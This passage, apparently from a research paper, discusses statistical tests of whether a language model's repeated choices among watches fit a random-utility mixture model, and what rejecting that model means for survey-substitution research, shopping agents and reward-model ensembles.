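The voters in this test are repeated replies from one language model. The mixture model would fit if the language model gave each watch a score, added random noise that didn't depend on the menu, and chose the watch with the highest total. Rejecting the mixture model rules out every such explanation, whatever the scores and noise distribution. One possible cause is that a watch's appeal depends on the other watches on the menu. This matters to researchers who use language models in place of survey participants and to developers of shopping agents, since both often assume that the language model has a stable ranking.

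A rejection for a population of annotators could have other explanations. Some annotators might lack a consistent ranking, or the people who judged one menu might differ systematically from those who judged another.

The result for the two models does not show that their pairwise choices are unrealizable, because the reported distances cover all the menus together and fewer than 2% of those menus were pairs. A reward ensemble only has to match the pairs, so it might still reproduce either model's pairwise shares exactly.

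Running the same test on annotators would require much more data per prompt than developers usually collect. Regenwetter and colleagues did not reanalyse Tversky's second experiment because three answers per pair were too few for their statistical method. Some public preference datasets have only slightly more answers per pair.
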